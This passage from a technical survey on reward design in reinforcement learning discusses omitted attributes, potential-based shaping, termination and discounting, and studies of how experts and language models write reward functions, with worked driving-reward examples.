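| Insulin, mainly the patient's health | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly the cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, balancing speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, average speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Direct prompting worked perfectly when the target was a single quantity with nothing to trade off, but it did badly on two of the other targets even with the detailed description. On the insulin task with the focus on health, it scored 0.16 with no description of the objectives, 0.27 with a description such as a careful person might write, and 0.21 with the detailed one. Each condition had only three runs, so these differences are well within the margin of error.

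EARS also failed on the balance between speed and safe distances, where it did worse than direct prompting when both methods had the less detailed description. It reached only 0.32 on the lockdown reward with the political cost.

In another test, the researchers used the target reward itself to answer the comparisons. After 2,000 comparisons, EARS scored 0.73 and 0.94 on the two lockdown rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 on the two insulin rewards. These scores may be somewhat inflated. The target reward can't be applied directly to an imagined trajectory, so the researchers used a substitute, which they fitted to the same 500 trajectories they used for scoring. When they skipped the conversation and built imagined trajectories from the simulator's raw variables, the insulin scores fell to 0.44 and 0.07, so thousands of comparisons were of limited use without a good choice of quantities.

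No human answered any of the comparisons. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say it is still unknown whether people can judge imagined trajectories, some of which may be physically impossible. A health official might not know how to judge a pandemic with no lockdown and hardly any patients. Also, few people would answer 2,000 such questions.

A reward can also combine measurements without explicit weights. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3 a description of what the user wanted and the outcome of a bargaining game, and used its yes-or-no judgment of whether the outcome fit the description as the reward. In one game, a single example with an explanation was enough for it to judge accurately. The trade-offs between measurements are then inside the language model, where nobody can check them as rates of exchange.

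### What happens to an attribute the reward leaves out

Leaving an attribute out of a weighted sum is the same as giving it a weight of zero, and no adjustment of the other weights can make up for this. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies how much harm the omission does. In its model, people value several attributes of the world and always want more of each. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot's reward covers only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps changing the world to increase that reward until it is as close as possible to its maximum.

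They first prove that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of the reward will be at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it and spend the freed resources on something the reward counts.

This isn't necessarily a disaster, since the lowest possible value may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the conditions under which the outcome becomes arbitrarily bad. One condition is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Formally, for every level of value, the states that are feasible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. This typically holds when each attribute brings diminishing returns. The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough.

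Suppose people care about a car's speed and its passengers' comfort. Each is measured on a scale that can go below zero, and the two can total at most 4. An amount x of either is worth 1 − 2^(−x), so each further unit adds less value, and amounts below zero quickly become very bad. The reward counts only speed.

| Speed | Comfort | Reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 0.94 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.50 |
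| 4 | 0 | 4 | 0.94 |
| 6 | −2 | 6 | −2.02 |
| 8 | −4 | 8 | −14.00 |

The critical point of Goodhart's law here is a speed of 2, beyond which the true value falls. At a speed of 4 the gain has disappeared, and after that the losses grow rapidly. If comfort could never fall below 1, the car would end up with a speed of 3 and a true value of 1.38, still higher than at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. Optimising a reward that included only two of these eventually left people worse off than at the start, whichever two were chosen.

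They suggest two remedies. If the robot keeps the omitted attributes constant, any gain in reward is a real gain, but the robot can't easily hold an attribute constant if nobody has listed it. Alternatively, people can keep changing the reward so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. In the example, they would reward speed until it reached 2 and then stop rewarding it. This is guaranteed to help only if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and if it never wastes resources. If it might be wasteful, the only safe choice in the model is to switch it off immediately.

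The theorem describes optimisation taken to its limit, but real training usually stops well before then. It also assumes that the attributes compete for resources. If careful driving improves both comfort and safety, a reward for comfort alone may do little damage to safety over the range that training reaches. Designers can't use the theorem to work out how far they are from the turning point.

### Extra reward for guidance

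Designers often add shaping rewards to guide an agent through a long task, and an obvious one is a bonus of 1 for each step towards the target. Suppose the target is five steps away and worth 10. An agent that goes straight there earns 15, and the run ends. An agent that steps back and forth without reaching the target earns 1 on every second step, or 50 in a run of 100 steps.

Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998 when they trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle. They rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, and it rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. Klassen (2016) quotes their report in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*.

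The slides present a solution that Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell published in 1999. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which can be a rough guess at how good it is to be there. For a step from s to s′, the agent receives this extra reward:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over the first three steps, after discounting, the extra rewards are:

- γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)
- γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)
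- γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)

Adding these up cancels γΦ(s₁) and γ²Φ(s₂) and leaves γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀). After T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the potential is zero wherever a run ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, which depends on where the run began but not on what the agent did. Every policy's return from a given start changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, adds that in a task that never ends, the final term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.

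In the example with the target, the potential could be minus the distance to the target, with no discounting. A step towards the target then earns 1 and a step away loses 1. Going back and forth earns nothing overall, and every route to the target earns 5 in total. According to Bahrpeyma, potential-based reward is essentially the only form of extra reward for moving between states that is safe when the designer knows nothing about the environment or the original reward.

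Wiewiora (2011), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives another explanation of why potential-based shaping is safe. Many agents learn by estimating how much reward each action will lead to. Wiewiora proved that, for common methods of this kind, adding the shaping reward has the same effect on behaviour as adding the potentials to the starting estimates and leaving the reward alone. Shaping of this type therefore gives the agent a first guess, which experience can correct, although a bad guess can make learning very slow.

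The guarantee holds only if the potential is zero at the end of a run. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that each step subtracts the potential the previous step added, but no step follows the last one to subtract what it added. Training runs usually have a time limit, and *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) points out that this leaves a term in the total reward that depends on where the agent is when time runs out. An agent can collect this extra reward by waiting in a state with a high potential, whether or not it completes the task.

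Language models that write reward functions don't necessarily follow the formula. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the rewards generated in its experiments lacked the formula's guarantee, and that bonuses given at every step can favour longer runs. *TACO* (2026), which trains language models to use tools, uses a difference of potentials. But its training method rescales rewards across groups of runs, so the paper presents the theorem as an argument that the approach is sound rather than as a full guarantee.

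### What ends a run, and how much the future counts

Like the discount factor, the rule for ending a run can change which policy is best even if every weight stays the same, and the two can interact. Suppose a trip takes 20 steps, and the car loses 1 per step and gains 20 on arriving at the last step. It could also crash on the first step and lose 5. The table shows the return for arriving and for crashing under two rules. Either the crash ends the run, or the car stands still and keeps losing 1 per step until step 20.

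| Discount factor | Arrive | Crash, and the run ends | Crash, and the run continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 0 | −5 | −24 |
| γ = 0.9 | −6.08 | −5 | −12.78 |

Without discounting, arriving is best under either rule. With γ = 0.9, the reward for arriving shrinks from 20 to 2.70 by the time the car gets it, and crashing becomes the better choice if it ends the run. The designers could prevent this by letting the penalties continue after a crash, raising the discount factor, or increasing the penalty for crashing. Someone who looked only at the weights would see a large reward for arriving and a penalty for crashing, and might well find nothing wrong.

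Potential-based shaping would not help, because it preserves whichever behavior earns the highest return under the original reward, and here that is crashing. Suppose the potential is minus the number of steps left to the destination, and zero after an arrival or a crash, as the theorem requires. Shaping then adds 20 to both returns, which become 13.92 for arriving and 15 for crashing. If the designers broke the rule and left the crashed car with a potential of −20, crashing would return only −3, and arriving would be best.

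## How experts misjudge their own reward functions

The procedures described so far are proposals, and most designers work more informally. They write a reward, train an agent, look at what it does, and edit the reward until they are satisfied. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied the consequences of this approach in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. Of the 24 practitioners they surveyed, 22 had used trial and error on their most recent reward function. Knox and colleagues had found the same practice throughout the driving research they reviewed. Eighteen of the 24 practitioners had judged their drafts by watching a trained agent, and only two had scored example trajectories.

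In the same simulated world, Booth and colleagues then trained agents on thousands of reward functions to see whether a reward that suits one learner also suits another. They also watched 30 experts each spend an hour designing rewards for that world.

### The Hungry Thirsty task

The simulated world, Hungry Thirsty, is a modified version of one that Singh, Lewis and Barto used in 2009. An agent spends 200 steps on a small square grid with a few walls. Food is in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary at random. At each step the agent moves one square, eats or drinks. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and a meal keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking at the water ends thirst, but on each later step thirst returns with probability 0.1.

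The agent's task is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry. The best policy is to drink when thirsty, walk to the food, eat until thirst returns, and go back to the water.

A reward function here is four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst. Booth and colleagues write them in this order: hungry and thirsty, hungry only, thirsty only, neither. The function [0, 0, 1, 1] gives 1 for every step without hunger, so its undiscounted return equals the task metric. A designer can also add shaping, for example some reward for not being thirsty, because the agent has to drink before it can eat.

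Reward design is rarely as easy as it was in this study, where the goal was measurable, the quantities were already chosen, and anyone who wrote down the task metric had a correct answer. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that their results therefore can't show how well people do when they also have to work out the metric.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues call a reward function overfit to a set-up (the learning algorithm, its settings and the environment) if another function does worse in that set-up but better across a wider range of set-ups.

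To look for overfitting, they tried nine values between −1 and 1 for each of the four numbers. They discarded functions that obviously rewarded the wrong behaviour, which left 5,196. For each function they trained ten agents by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return each action will bring, and counted the steps without hunger over all 2,000 training runs. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the estimates, and ranked the functions again.

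They also compared Q-learning with PPO, A2C and DDQN, which use neural networks. These are much slower to train, so this comparison covered only 107 reward functions, all written by the experts in the other half of the research. The table shows how well the rankings agreed.

| What changed | Reward functions | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor, 0.99 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
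| Discount factor, 0.8 or 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate, 0.25 or 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| Algorithm, PPO or A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| Algorithm, PPO or Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Algorithm, the other four pairs | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Knowing that a reward did well with a discount factor of 0.99 thus barely helped predict how it would do with 0.8. Agents trained on [−1, −1, −1, 0.1] avoided hunger for about 47 of the 200 steps in a run with a discount factor of 0.8, but for only about 6 with 0.99. This is probably because a penalty of 1 at every step adds up to −100 in the long run with 0.99 but only −5 with 0.8, so the agent's estimates take much longer to settle with 0.99.

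Some of the disagreement between rankings must be noise. Ten agents per function is a small sample, and even repeating the same set-up would not produce identical rankings. The most striking examples were also picked for having the largest gaps among many. Agents trained with the function [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1] at first averaged 46 steps without hunger per run with DDQN and almost none with A2C. In 30 further trials the averages were about 28 and 3, which is still a large difference.

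Booth and colleagues also retested the top functions with 1,000 new agents each. In 16 of 18 comparisons, the best function for one set-up beat a leading function from another. The two exceptions were at discount factors of 0.8 and 0.5, where the winner at 0.99 did at least as well as the functions that had come first. Some rewards evidently carry over, but a designer who tests only one set-up can't tell which ones. The plain task metric, [0, 0, 1, 1], was the best of the 107 functions for both PPO and A2C.

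The score in these experiments adds up performance over all of training, so it depends on how fast an agent learns as well as on what it ends up doing. A reward can therefore be overfit without being misspecified, since it may rank policies correctly and still be hard for a particular algorithm to learn from.

Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair. If a team tunes a reward until its own algorithm does well, then trains a rival algorithm on the same reward, the rival may do worse only because nobody tuned the reward for it. Booth and colleagues recommend defining two versions of the reward, a fixed one that states the task and another to tune for the learner. The fixed version can then serve as the task metric.

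### Thirty experts with an hour each

The participants were one postdoctoral researcher, 22 graduate students and 7 advanced undergraduates from four American research universities, so "expert" here mostly means a well-trained student. All had used reinforcement learning in research, studied its methods or passed a course that covered it in depth.

Each participant chose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and had to train at least three agents. They thought aloud throughout. Charts showed how the task metric and the agent's return changed during training, and where on the grid the agent spent its time. Participants then submitted their best combination. They received $40, plus $10 if their agent came in the top ten. The first 12 worked on a 6 × 6 grid, but they found it so difficult that the other 18 got a 4 × 4 grid.

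Booth and colleagues judged each submitted reward function without a learning stage. They computed a near-optimal policy for it directly and checked whether that policy avoided hunger as well as the optimal policy for the task metric did. They call a function valid for a layout if it passes this test. An invalid function is misspecified, so a better learner would not solve the problem.

| Result | Participants |
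|---|---|
| Valid with food and water close together | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Valid with food and water as far apart as possible | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Added shaping | 29 of 30 (97%) |
| Overfit the reward to an algorithm | 15 of 22 (68%) |
| Judged how good each state is on its own | 25 of 30 (83%) |
| Mentioned that rewards add up over time | 9 of 30 (30%) |

The far layout was hard on both grids. On the larger grid, 4 of 12 reward functions were valid, and on the smaller, 10 of 18 were. The shaping was unnecessary because every available algorithm could learn from the task metric alone. Participants tried 4.1 different functions on average, and only two people tried just one.

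The overfitting figure deserves more caution than the others. It covers the 22 participants who had tried several functions and submitted one that was valid at least in the easy layouts. Booth and colleagues retrained agents on all of each participant's functions, with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C instead of the participant's own settings. They counted a participant as overfitting if any earlier function beat the submitted one with any of the three algorithms, by an average of at least four steps without hunger per run. For someone with four functions, that meant nine comparisons, any one of which was enough to count them as overfitting. A person who chose the best function overall but not the best one for A2C would count as overfitting, as would someone who chose badly.

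One participant, P20, tried [−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 1], which averaged 28 steps without hunger per run with DDQN, and then submitted [−5, 15, 5, 100], which averaged 0.2. The submitted function is roughly the earlier one multiplied by a hundred. Scaling alone doesn't change the best policy, but very large rewards can make a neural network difficult to train.

### One participant's reward, worked by hand

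P23 submitted the reward function [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0], which was valid with food and water in adjacent corners but not in opposite ones. The distance between food and water matters, and on the 4 × 4 grid it ranges from 3 to 9 steps.

The calculation compares two policies. Under the first, the agent stays at the water and drinks forever. Under the second, it repeatedly drinks, walks towards the food, eats until it gets thirsty and walks back. If it gets thirsty on the way to the food, it turns round early. The calculation is an estimate that ignores discounting, the 200-step limit and the agent's starting position. It also assumes that the agent never gets thirsty on the same step as it drinks.

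The agent at the water is always hungry and never thirsty, so it earns 0.5 per step wherever the food is.

The commuter's probability of still not being thirsty after n steps is 0.9ⁿ. It reaches the food without getting thirsty on 73 percent of trips when the food is 3 steps away, but on only 39 percent when it is 9 steps away. Adding up these probabilities gives the average length of each part of a trip. With the food 3 steps away, the commuter spends an average of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 ≈ 2.4 steps walking out without thirst.

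| Part of the trip | Reward per step | Average steps, food 3 away | Average steps, food 9 away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking out, not thirsty | 0.5 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Eating, not thirsty | 1 | 6.6 | 3.5 |
| The step on which thirst strikes | −0.05 if walking, 0.5 if eating | 1 | 1 |
| Walking back, thirsty | −0.05 | 2.7 | 6.1 |
| Drinking | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Whole trip** | | **13.7** | **17.1** |

The total reward for a trip is about 8.5 in the near layout and 6.6 in the far one. Dividing by the number of steps gives these results:

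| | Commuting | Staying at the water | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food 3 steps away | 0.62 | 0.50 | Commuting |
| Food 9 steps away | 0.39 | 0.50 | Staying |

The two policies earn the same at a distance of about five steps. If the agent could also become thirsty while drinking, staying would earn about 0.45 and commuting would earn almost the same as before, so their ranking would not change.

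In the far layout, a commuter would avoid hunger on about 23 percent of steps, while an agent at the water is hungry the whole time. P23's reward therefore favours the policy that fails the task completely. The plain task metric avoids this problem because staying at the water earns nothing at any distance.

A designer who tests only the near layout doesn't see this problem, because the agent goes back and forth between the food and water, and the task metric and the return rise together. Participants got a new random layout each time they trained an agent, but two thirds of the possible placements put the food and water in adjacent corners. Someone who trained the required three agents had about a 30 percent chance of never seeing the food and water in opposite corners. A designer who did see an agent lingering at the water might have concluded that it hadn't found the food yet. In the survey,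 11 of the 24 practitioners said they had responded to disappointing performance by changing the algorithm or its settings.

### Judging each state on its own

From the transcripts, Booth and colleagues found that participants most commonly chose their numbers by grading how good it is to be in each state. P25, for example, gave 1 to being neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 to being both, reasoned that avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, and settled on [−1, 0.3, −0.35, 1]. The best policy under this function is to drink forever. By the same estimate as before, staying at the water earns 0.3 per step, while commuting to food 9 steps away earns about −0.08.

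P25's grades reasonably describe how the agent is doing at a given moment. But the agent maximises their total over time, and staying forever in a mildly good state may add up to more than reaching an excellent state that is accessible only through bad ones. A designer therefore has to consider how long the agent will spend in each state, which depends on the layout and the policy.

Changing one of P23's numbers shows how little we learn from grading states one at a time. If the reward for being hungry but not thirsty falls from 0.5 to 0, the function becomes [−0.05, 0, 0.5, 1]. Being neither hungry nor thirsty is still the best state, and being both is still the worst, so either version would probably look fine to someone grading each state separately. But staying at the water now earns nothing, while commuting earns about 0.2 per step even in the far layout.

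P23 was one of the few participants who thought about how rewards add up. During the session, P23 remarked that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was a mistake, because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the function P23 submitted contains such a reward. Knowing the principle is apparently not enough, perhaps because the same reward value is harmless at 3 steps and ruinous at 9, and few people would work that out in their heads.

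Other participants reasoned about a whole trip. P5 noticed that a heavy penalty for being both hungry and thirsty would discourage the agent from going to the food at all, because it would receive the penalty on the way back to the water. Half of the participants explained a perceived error at least once before changing their function, so at least some of the changes were reasoned. Booth and colleagues cite earlier research by Knox and Stone, which found that people without expertise make the same mistake when they train an agent by giving it feedback, so training in reinforcement learning does not seem to prevent it.

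### Later studies with practitioners

In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025), Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues also used Hungry Thirsty, but gave 11 practitioners the easier task of choosing the better of two reward functions rather than writing one. The functions were ones that Booth and colleagues had collected, or rescaled versions of them. Participants could also watch videos of 12 runs, ranked from best to worst. The researchers trained agents on both functions and counted the one that led to better performance as the better function.

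With no further help, participants chose correctly 65 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Six of the 11 did no better than chance. People had difficulty recognising a good reward even when they saw one, which suggests that the pressure of writing a reward in an hour was not the only trouble in the earlier study. But the researchers had deliberately picked pairs of functions that differed in scale or graded states one at a time, so participants might do better on more ordinary pairs. When participants also saw a score for how well each function agreed with the ranking of the 12 runs, they chose correctly 93 percent of the time.

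*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a replication outside Hungry Thirsty. The study's 11 participants all had advanced degrees and used reinforcement learning in their work, which partly answers the objection about students. They set eight reward weights for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a spacecraft has to touch down between two flags. They could not train agents while setting the weights, but they saw 15 pairs of video clips, with a domain expert's preference in each pair and the return their current weights gave each clip.

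Five participants had only this information. They adjusted their weights 50 times on average, and the researchers then trained agents on the resulting rewards. Agents trained on four of the five rewards never landed on the pad, while those trained on the fifth succeeded 99 percent of the time. The other six participants also saw a score for agreement with the expert. Agents trained on their rewards succeeded 63 percent of the time on average, though one of these rewards also led to complete failure. The averages are very uncertain with groups this small, but the four complete failures in the first group are harder to dismiss.

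The published weights suggest how some of them came about. One participant gave 5 points for every step in which a side engine fired and 100 for a safe landing. Before discounting, an agent that fires the engine for 21 steps earns more from firing it than from landing. This is the same mistake as the reward for standing at the water. The participant also gave 20 points for a crash. Two others, one in each group, gave a positive weight to the change in distance from the pad, which rewards the lander for flying away from it. Neither of their rewards produced a landing on the pad.

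Ten of the 11 participants added intermediate rewards, as did 29 of 30 in Hungry Thirsty, but in this task the habit may be justified. The one participant who rewarded only a safe landing got a success rate of 17 percent, while four of the rewards with intermediate terms succeeded at least 99 percent of the time. Intermediate rewards were unnecessary in Hungry Thirsty, but that finding doesn't apply to a task in which an agent rarely succeeds by accident.

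### Language models that use trial and error

Language models can now do the trial and error themselves. A model writes several reward functions as code, a program trains an agent on each, and the model revises the most successful one using the results. In one round of Eureka, a method of this kind, a language model wrote eight rewards for a robot arm that had to press a button. All eight ran without errors, but the agents trained on them succeeded between 0 and 89 percent of the time. Testing this many drafts makes up for many poor guesses, which is not possible with the direct prompting that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried.

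*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), from researchers at Anthropic and the University of Edinburgh, compares six such methods on simulated robots. It also tests 30 design choices, such as how much of its earlier work the language model is shown. Only four choices clearly helped across the tasks, and many of the researchers' own ideas made little difference. This resembles the overfitting that Booth and colleagues found, but it affects techniques for writing rewards rather than the rewards themselves. A technique can seem to work because of the tasks and methods on which its inventors tried it.

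Automated search could catch a fault like P23's if someone includes the far layout in the tests and scores the agents by steps without hunger, but it can't catch a fault in the score itself. Some of the methods select rewards by a score that comes with the benchmark, and others use a model that can interpret images to judge pictures of the agent's behaviour.

Two of the researchers checked the benchmark scores by watching recordings of the trained agents. Of 67 policies for making a humanoid robot walk or crawl, nine reached at least 75 percent of the benchmark's reward, and all nine looked unnatural to them. The researchers then wrote simple programs that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place. These reached comparable scores, so the fault lay in the benchmark's reward rather than in the training. In another task, a robot that was supposed to scratch a patient's itch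 scored well even though it at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain.

The study had only two raters, both of them authors, so it is weak evidence of how people in general would judge the behaviour. The two agreed closely on whether a task had been completed, with a correlation of 0.83. Their agreement with the benchmark was 0.78 for simple tasks with a robot arm, 0.36 for the tasks of assisting a patient, and 0.26 for the humanoid robot. Low agreement doesn't always mean that the benchmark was wrong, because people can't see forces in a video and find it hard to judge the speed of a robot with a strange gait.

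An automated judge has the same difficulty. The image model scored some clips in which the camera angle hid the outcome of the task. The researchers discovered this only when they looked at the clips themselves, and had to make new ones from a better angle.

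## Testing a draft reward on example outcomes

When designers judge a reward by watching a trained agent, they can't easily tell a fault in the reward from a fault in the learning. They can avoid this by writing down a few possible outcomes, adding up the reward each would earn, and checking whether the totals make sense. Knox and colleagues built their survey of driving research around eight checks. Two are short calculations of this kind, and most of the others need only a careful reading of the reward.

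| Check | Sign of trouble | Meaning of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward guides behaviour, with no guarantee or good argument that this is safe | Flaw |
| Preference ordering | The reward ranks two trajectories the opposite way from people | Flaw |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more risk than people would | Flaw |
| Learnable loophole | A trained agent behaves badly and the reward encourages it | Flaw |
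| Missing attribute | The reward ignores an outcome people care about | Flaw |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms measure the same outcome | Warning |
| Trial-and-error design | The designers tuned the reward by watching agents learn | Warning |
| Incomplete description | A paper omits the reward function, discount factor, rule for ending a run or length of a time step | Warning |

The warnings are reasons to look more closely at a reward. For example, a penalty for collisions and a penalty for repair costs both count damage to the car, but the first also covers injured people and the second also covers ordinary wear. Separating the overlapping part may be better than deleting either term. Knox and colleagues accept trial and error when designers are tuning a shaping reward that they keep separate, and when an agent's behaviour changes their minds about what the task is.

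An earlier version of the paper listed a missing attribute as only a warning. A reward that ignores something important is certainly flawed, but people first have to agree on what is important, and they haven't done so for driving.

### Ranking a crash, a parked car and a successful trip

Suppose a car's reward gives a return of 10 for a successful 10 km trip, 0 for staying parked, and −50 for a trip that ends in a crash halfway. These returns come from Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*.

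For the ordering check, the designer picks two trajectories whose ranking people would readily agree on and compares their returns. Nearly everyone would rather leave a car parked than send it to a certain crash. The reward passes this check because it gives the parked car 0 and the crash −50, and it also ranks the successful trip above both.

Knox calls this test the most powerful method he knows for finding faults in a reward. A single mismatch between how the reward ranks two trajectories and how people rank them proves that the reward is flawed, but it shows how serious the flaw is only if people feel strongly about the pair. Passing proves much less, because the test covers only the trajectories that someone thought to compare.

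Designers can also compare policies whose outcomes depend on chance. A car that arrives on 90% of trips and crashes on the other 10% has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4. It therefore scores higher than a parked car, even though few people would ride in it.

The same comparison can test one attribute before the rest of the reward exists. For example, it shows that an obvious measure of progress, the fraction of the route completed, is wrong. Knox and colleagues imagine one car that always stops exactly halfway and another that completes half its trips and never starts the others. Both average 0.5, but the researchers would much rather use a service that cancels half the time than one that always drops them halfway.

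### How many crashes a reward accepts

The third check asks how much risk a reward tolerates. If p is the probability that a trip succeeds, there is some value of p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. This value is called the indifference point. In the example:

10p − 50(1 − p) = 0

So 60p = 50 and p = 5/6, or five successful trips for every crash. Knox and colleagues convert this into a distance, counting the half trip before the crash as well:

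km per collision = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip = (5 + 0.5) × 10 = 55

Any car that drives more than 55 km per collision would be acceptable under this reward. Someone who commuted 20 km a day in such a car might crash every three days. That crash rate is much easier to judge than a penalty of −50, which might have looked severe next to a reward of 10.

A designer can also start from an acceptable distance between collisions and work backwards. If that distance is one million kilometres, p/(1 − p) has to be 1,000,000/10 − 0.5 = 99,999.5. Staying parked earns nothing, so the penalty for a crash must be 99,999.5 times the reward for a successful trip. That makes the return for a crash −999,995, or about −1,000,000. A successful trip earns 1 per kilometre, so the penalty has to cancel the reward from about a million kilometres of driving.

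The return for staying parked matters too. If the designers add a penalty of 5 for not making the trip, perhaps to get the car moving, the indifference point falls to 3/4 and the distance to 35 km. Driving is now worthwhile under the reward even with more frequent crashes, although the crash penalty hasn't changed.

Knox and colleagues suggest setting such penalties by expressing every outcome in money. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020. Suppose that a completed 10 km trip is worth $10 and that one collision in a hundred kills somebody. The average collision then costs $116,000 in deaths alone, so the indifference point is about 116,000 km per collision. Anyone who finds this too lenient can at least say which figure they would change.

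Even a suitable penalty may not reach the learner intact, because some training programs clip rewards, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest limit. Knox warns about this with the example of −1,000,000 for a collision and 1 for arriving. If a program clips rewards to between −1 and 1, the collision penalty shrinks to −1, the same size as the reward for arriving. On 10 km trips where staying parked earns nothing, driving with a collision every 15 km would then score as well as staying parked.

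Discounting can have a similar effect. The calculations above leave it out, as do those of Knox and colleagues, who consider this correct for tasks that end. But most driving agents train with a discount factor, often 0.99, and time steps of a tenth of a second. With those values, a crash 23 seconds ahead counts for a tenth of its penalty and a crash a minute ahead for about 0.2 percent, so the agent has almost no reason to avoid a decision that leads to trouble a minute later. Knox and colleagues recommend that designers specify the task without discounting and treat the learning algorithm's discount factor as a separate setting.

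### The survey of driving rewards

Knox and colleagues surveyed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. These included all the papers they had found at leading robotics and machine-learning venues when they began, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They studied ten of the 19 in detail and wrote to the researchers for missing information. Only one of the ten papers had fully described its reward function, discount factor, rule for ending a run and length of a time step.

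Thirteen of the rewards included shaping, such as a bonus for keeping away from other vehicles or a penalty for not steering straight. Eight of these were among the ten rewards that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the reward for the task itself, and none discussed whether the shaping was safe, for example because it was based on potentials. Only three reported the returns their agents achieved. In the other five, a reader who sees frequent collisions can't tell whether the agent learned badly or learned exactly the behavior that was rewarded.

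Nine of the ten rewards allowed a comparison between staying parked and crashing halfway, and seven of those nine gave the crash a higher return. Knox and colleagues didn't calculate returns for the rewards in the remaining papers, but they suspected a similar proportion would do the same.

The table gives the estimated returns for five of the rewards:

- Dosovitskiy and colleagues' reward for CARLA, a widely used driving simulator
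- Liang and colleagues' reward for CIRL, a system that drives from camera images
- Chen and colleagues' reward for driving through a roundabout
- Isele and colleagues' reward for crossing intersections
- Cai and colleagues' reward for LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds

| Reward | Crash halfway | Parked | Success | Successes required per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | None |
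| CIRL | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | None |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 | None |
| Intersections | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 5 |
| LeTS-Drive | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 25 |

The CARLA reward gives 1 point for each metre of progress. In the crash that Knox and colleagues consider, the car loses 2 points for leaving its lane and only 0.00002 for the damage, so any crash after the first few metres scores higher than staying parked. CIRL's car receives a reward equal to its speed in km/h ten times a second. At 60 km/h, it takes the car a fifth of a second to make up the 100-point penalty for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian.

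The roundabout reward has another fault. Its car loses 1 point for every second, 10 for a collision and 1 for leaving its lane. If something blocks the road for more than about 11 seconds, the car scores higher by driving into it than by waiting. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that rewards for progress can produce this behaviour, because the penalty for waiting keeps growing while the penalty for a crash is fixed.

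The two rewards that passed the ordering check did badly on the next one. Knox and colleagues' formula puts the highest acceptable crash rate at one collision every 0.11 km for the intersection reward and one every 1.02 km for the LeTS-Drive reward. For comparison, they estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate for all drivers of that age by 37. Even the LeTS-Drive rate is 2,000 times that estimate. So none of the nine rewards required safer driving than that of drunk teenagers.

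The distances make these two rewards look worse than they are, because the routes were only about 20 and 40 metres long and went through difficult places. A simulator may also count scrapes that nobody would report to the police. But the number of successes per crash doesn't depend on route length, and one crash for every five crossings is unacceptable anywhere. One of the seven rewards that preferred the crash came from a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say it shouldn't be held to the standards of real roads.

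All these returns are estimates based on assumed speeds and routes, and mistakes are easy to make. The published appendix gives the LeTS-Drive crash a return of −515.71, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Including that part gives −2,342, the figure in the table, and only this figure produces the published distance of 1.02 km.

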